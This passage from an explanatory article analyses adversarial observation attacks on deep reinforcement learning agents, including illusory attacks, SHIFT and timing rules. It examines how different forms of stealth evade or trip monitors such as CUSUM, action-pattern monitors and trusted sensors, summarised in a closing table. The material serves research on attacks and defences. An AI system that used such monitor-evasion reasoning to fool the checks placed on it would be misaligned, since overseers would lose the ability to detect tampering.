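Starting late is just as difficult. In a task with deterministic physics, the current observation and action fully determine the next observation, so once the agent has received one genuine observation, any false one contradicts it. An undetectable attack therefore has to begin at the first step, because only the initial observation is random. In a noisier environment, the attacker can start later and choose among several plausible next observations.

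Even the ε-illusory attack is trained mainly to avoid breaks. In practice, Franzmeyer and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with a simpler penalty, the squared distance between each false observation and the one that should have followed, given the previous false observation and the agent's action. During training, the weight of this penalty rises while its average over the last 50 steps is above the limit, and falls otherwise. An attacker who alternated between true and false observations would incur the penalty at nearly every switch.

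### Where the illusion fails

The perfect attack requires the attacker to know exactly how the environment behaves, and Franzmeyer and colleagues tested it only in simulation. They also assume that the agent doesn't receive its true reward during an attack. In CartPole, an agent earns one point for each step the pole stays up, so a reward of 30 instead of 500 means the real pole fell after about 30 steps. Anyone who timed the episode would notice the early fall, but only after it had happened.

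High-dimensional observations are another obstacle. The tasks used at most 17 numbers per observation. The team notes that the error of a standard estimate of such distributions shrinks as N^(−4/(4 + d)), where N is the number of samples and d the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes about 38 times as much data with 17 dimensions, and about 10⁵³¹ times as much with the 7,056 pixels of an 84 × 84 image. Real images are far more regular than this formula assumes, but Sun and colleagues also conclude that illusory attacks do not scale to images.

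Two later methods approximate the idea for images, but neither keeps the guarantee. *CIVA* (2026) tested an attack that penalizes the distance between each altered frame and a predicted clean frame. This keeps single frames plausible but doesn't ensure that whole sequences appear as often as they would without an attack. Sun and colleagues' SHIFT attack requires only that a false frame could follow from recent ones. If the agent sees unusual but possible traffic in every game of Freeway, a monitor that knows how common such traffic is could gradually detect the attack.

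The SHIFT-I variant, which keeps up an imaginary sequence, also ignores the agent's latest action when it generates a frame, so it might show a paddle moving down just after the agent moved it up. The two monitors in Sun and colleagues' experiment measured only how much the picture changed between frames, so they would not check for this mismatch.

Like SHIFT-I, any consistent attack can be exposed by a single genuine observation. Suppose that a second sensor, which the attacker can't reach, checks a random 1% of steps. An attack on every step would last 100 steps on average before the sensor exposed it, and would have almost no chance of going undetected through a 1,000-step game. An attack on only two steps would escape the check 98% of the time.

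### Neither necessary nor sufficient

SHIFT altered every frame of Freeway without triggering either of the two monitors that Sun and colleagues tried, so an attack can evade some monitors without being rare.

Attacking rarely is also not enough to avoid detection. Suppose an attacker alters one frame in a 1,000-step game of Pong so that the ball appears half a screen away from its position in the frames before and after. A monitor that checks the ball's movement against its maximum speed can raise an alarm immediately, because the ball can't travel that far between frames in normal play.

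### Harmful moments are often conspicuous

Monitors can also track the agent's results. The undefended Pong agent in Sun and colleagues' experiments won all ten unattacked games 21 to 0, so even one lost point would be unusual. An attack that alters two frames to make the agent lose a point may be much easier to detect from the score than from the frames.

Suppose that a self-driving car crashes in 5% of normal test episodes and 90% of attacked ones. A crash is then 18 times as likely under attack, so observing one provides 2.9 nats of evidence of an attack. The weak attack in the earlier examples, which shifts the mean residual by half a standard deviation, would have to strike at 23 steps visible to the detector to provide as much evidence.

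This evidence can reveal that someone is attacking a fleet of cars, but only after cars have crashed. On its own, it also doesn't show that an attack was the cause, because a software fault or bad weather could make crashes more common too.

An attacker can delay discovery by continuing to send false observations after the damage is done, so that the agent still sees an empty road. Hiding the consequences of a short attack may therefore require prolonging it.

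### Two opposite rules for choosing when to strike

The conflict between doing harm and staying hidden appears in the literature as two contradictory timing rules. Li and colleagues describe both in their paper on Deep-Attack. For harm, the attacker strikes when the agent strongly prefers one action, which is Lin and colleagues' rule. For stealth, they write, some papers strike only when the agent's action values hardly differ. The measure is the variance of these values,

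v(s) = sum over actions of (Q(s, a) − average Q)² / (number of actions − 1)

and the attacker waits until it is low. Li and colleagues call the two rules "quite opposite". They do not name the papers that use the low-variance rule.

The rule makes some sense if the monitor watches the agent's behavior. When the actions are about equally good, a wrong one looks ordinary and has no striking consequences. A smaller perturbation may also be enough to change the agent's choice. But the rule doesn't make an altered frame look any more genuine if the perturbation stays the same size.

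The low-variance rule also makes rare attacks nearly useless. Suppose the ball is close to the paddle and the agent's three actions have values of 0.9, −0.7 and −0.8. The variance is 0.91, and forcing the worst action lowers the agent's expected reward by 1.7 points. When the ball is far away, the values might be 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The variance is 0.0001, and forcing the worst action lowers the expected reward by only 0.02 points. An attacker who follows the rule would have to attack about 85 times to do as much harm as one attack near the paddle.

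Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same variance formula in the opposite way, arguing that attacking a high-variance frame reduces the agent's expected reward more. (They write at one point in their proof that low-variance frames are better targets, but this contradicts the result they set out to prove.) They assume that higher variance goes with larger loss from the attack, which is plausible but not always true. If only one of many actions is disastrous, the variance can be modest even though the possible loss is large.

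Xiao and colleagues used the formula to choose frames from which to calculate a single perturbation, not to decide when to attack. They then added that perturbation to every later frame.

### Which stealth works against which monitor

A perturbation can be small, rare, spaced out or consistent, and each of these properties hides it from different monitors.

| Form of stealth | Can work against | Tends to fail against |
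|---|---|---|
| Small: each observation stays close to the truth | People, and monitors that flag large single residuals | Monitors that add up weak evidence over many steps, and tests for the traces of an attacker's search |
| Rare: few steps are false | Monitors that need a lot of evidence from one episode, and occasional checks with a trusted sensor | Monitors that recognize single false observations with very few false alarms, and records of crashes or lost points |
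| Spaced: false steps are far apart | Run rules, short moving windows and CUSUM with a high drift | Monitors that compare neighboring observations, and monitors that count flags regardless of order |
| Consistent: false observations follow from each other | Monitors that compare neighboring observations or model the whole sequence | Trusted sensors, and records of what really happened |

*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* describes a monitor that ignores the images and uses the KL divergence to compare the agent's pattern of actions in the current game with its pattern in normal games. In Pong, the monitor detected all five attacks tested without a miss or a false alarm. But the paper acknowledges that the monitor is designed for attacks that continue throughout an episode, and that an attacker could evade it by striking less often.

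Some of these properties conflict, so a defender has reason to combine monitors. The earlier attack on every other step never triggers CUSUM with a drift of 1.5, but if its false frames contradict the genuine ones, it produces a break at nearly every step. Joining the false frames into one consistent run removes most of the breaks but gives a trusted sensor more time to detect a false frame. A two-step attack on a single point of Pong is still difficult to catch because it produces only two breaks and usually ends before the sensor's next check.
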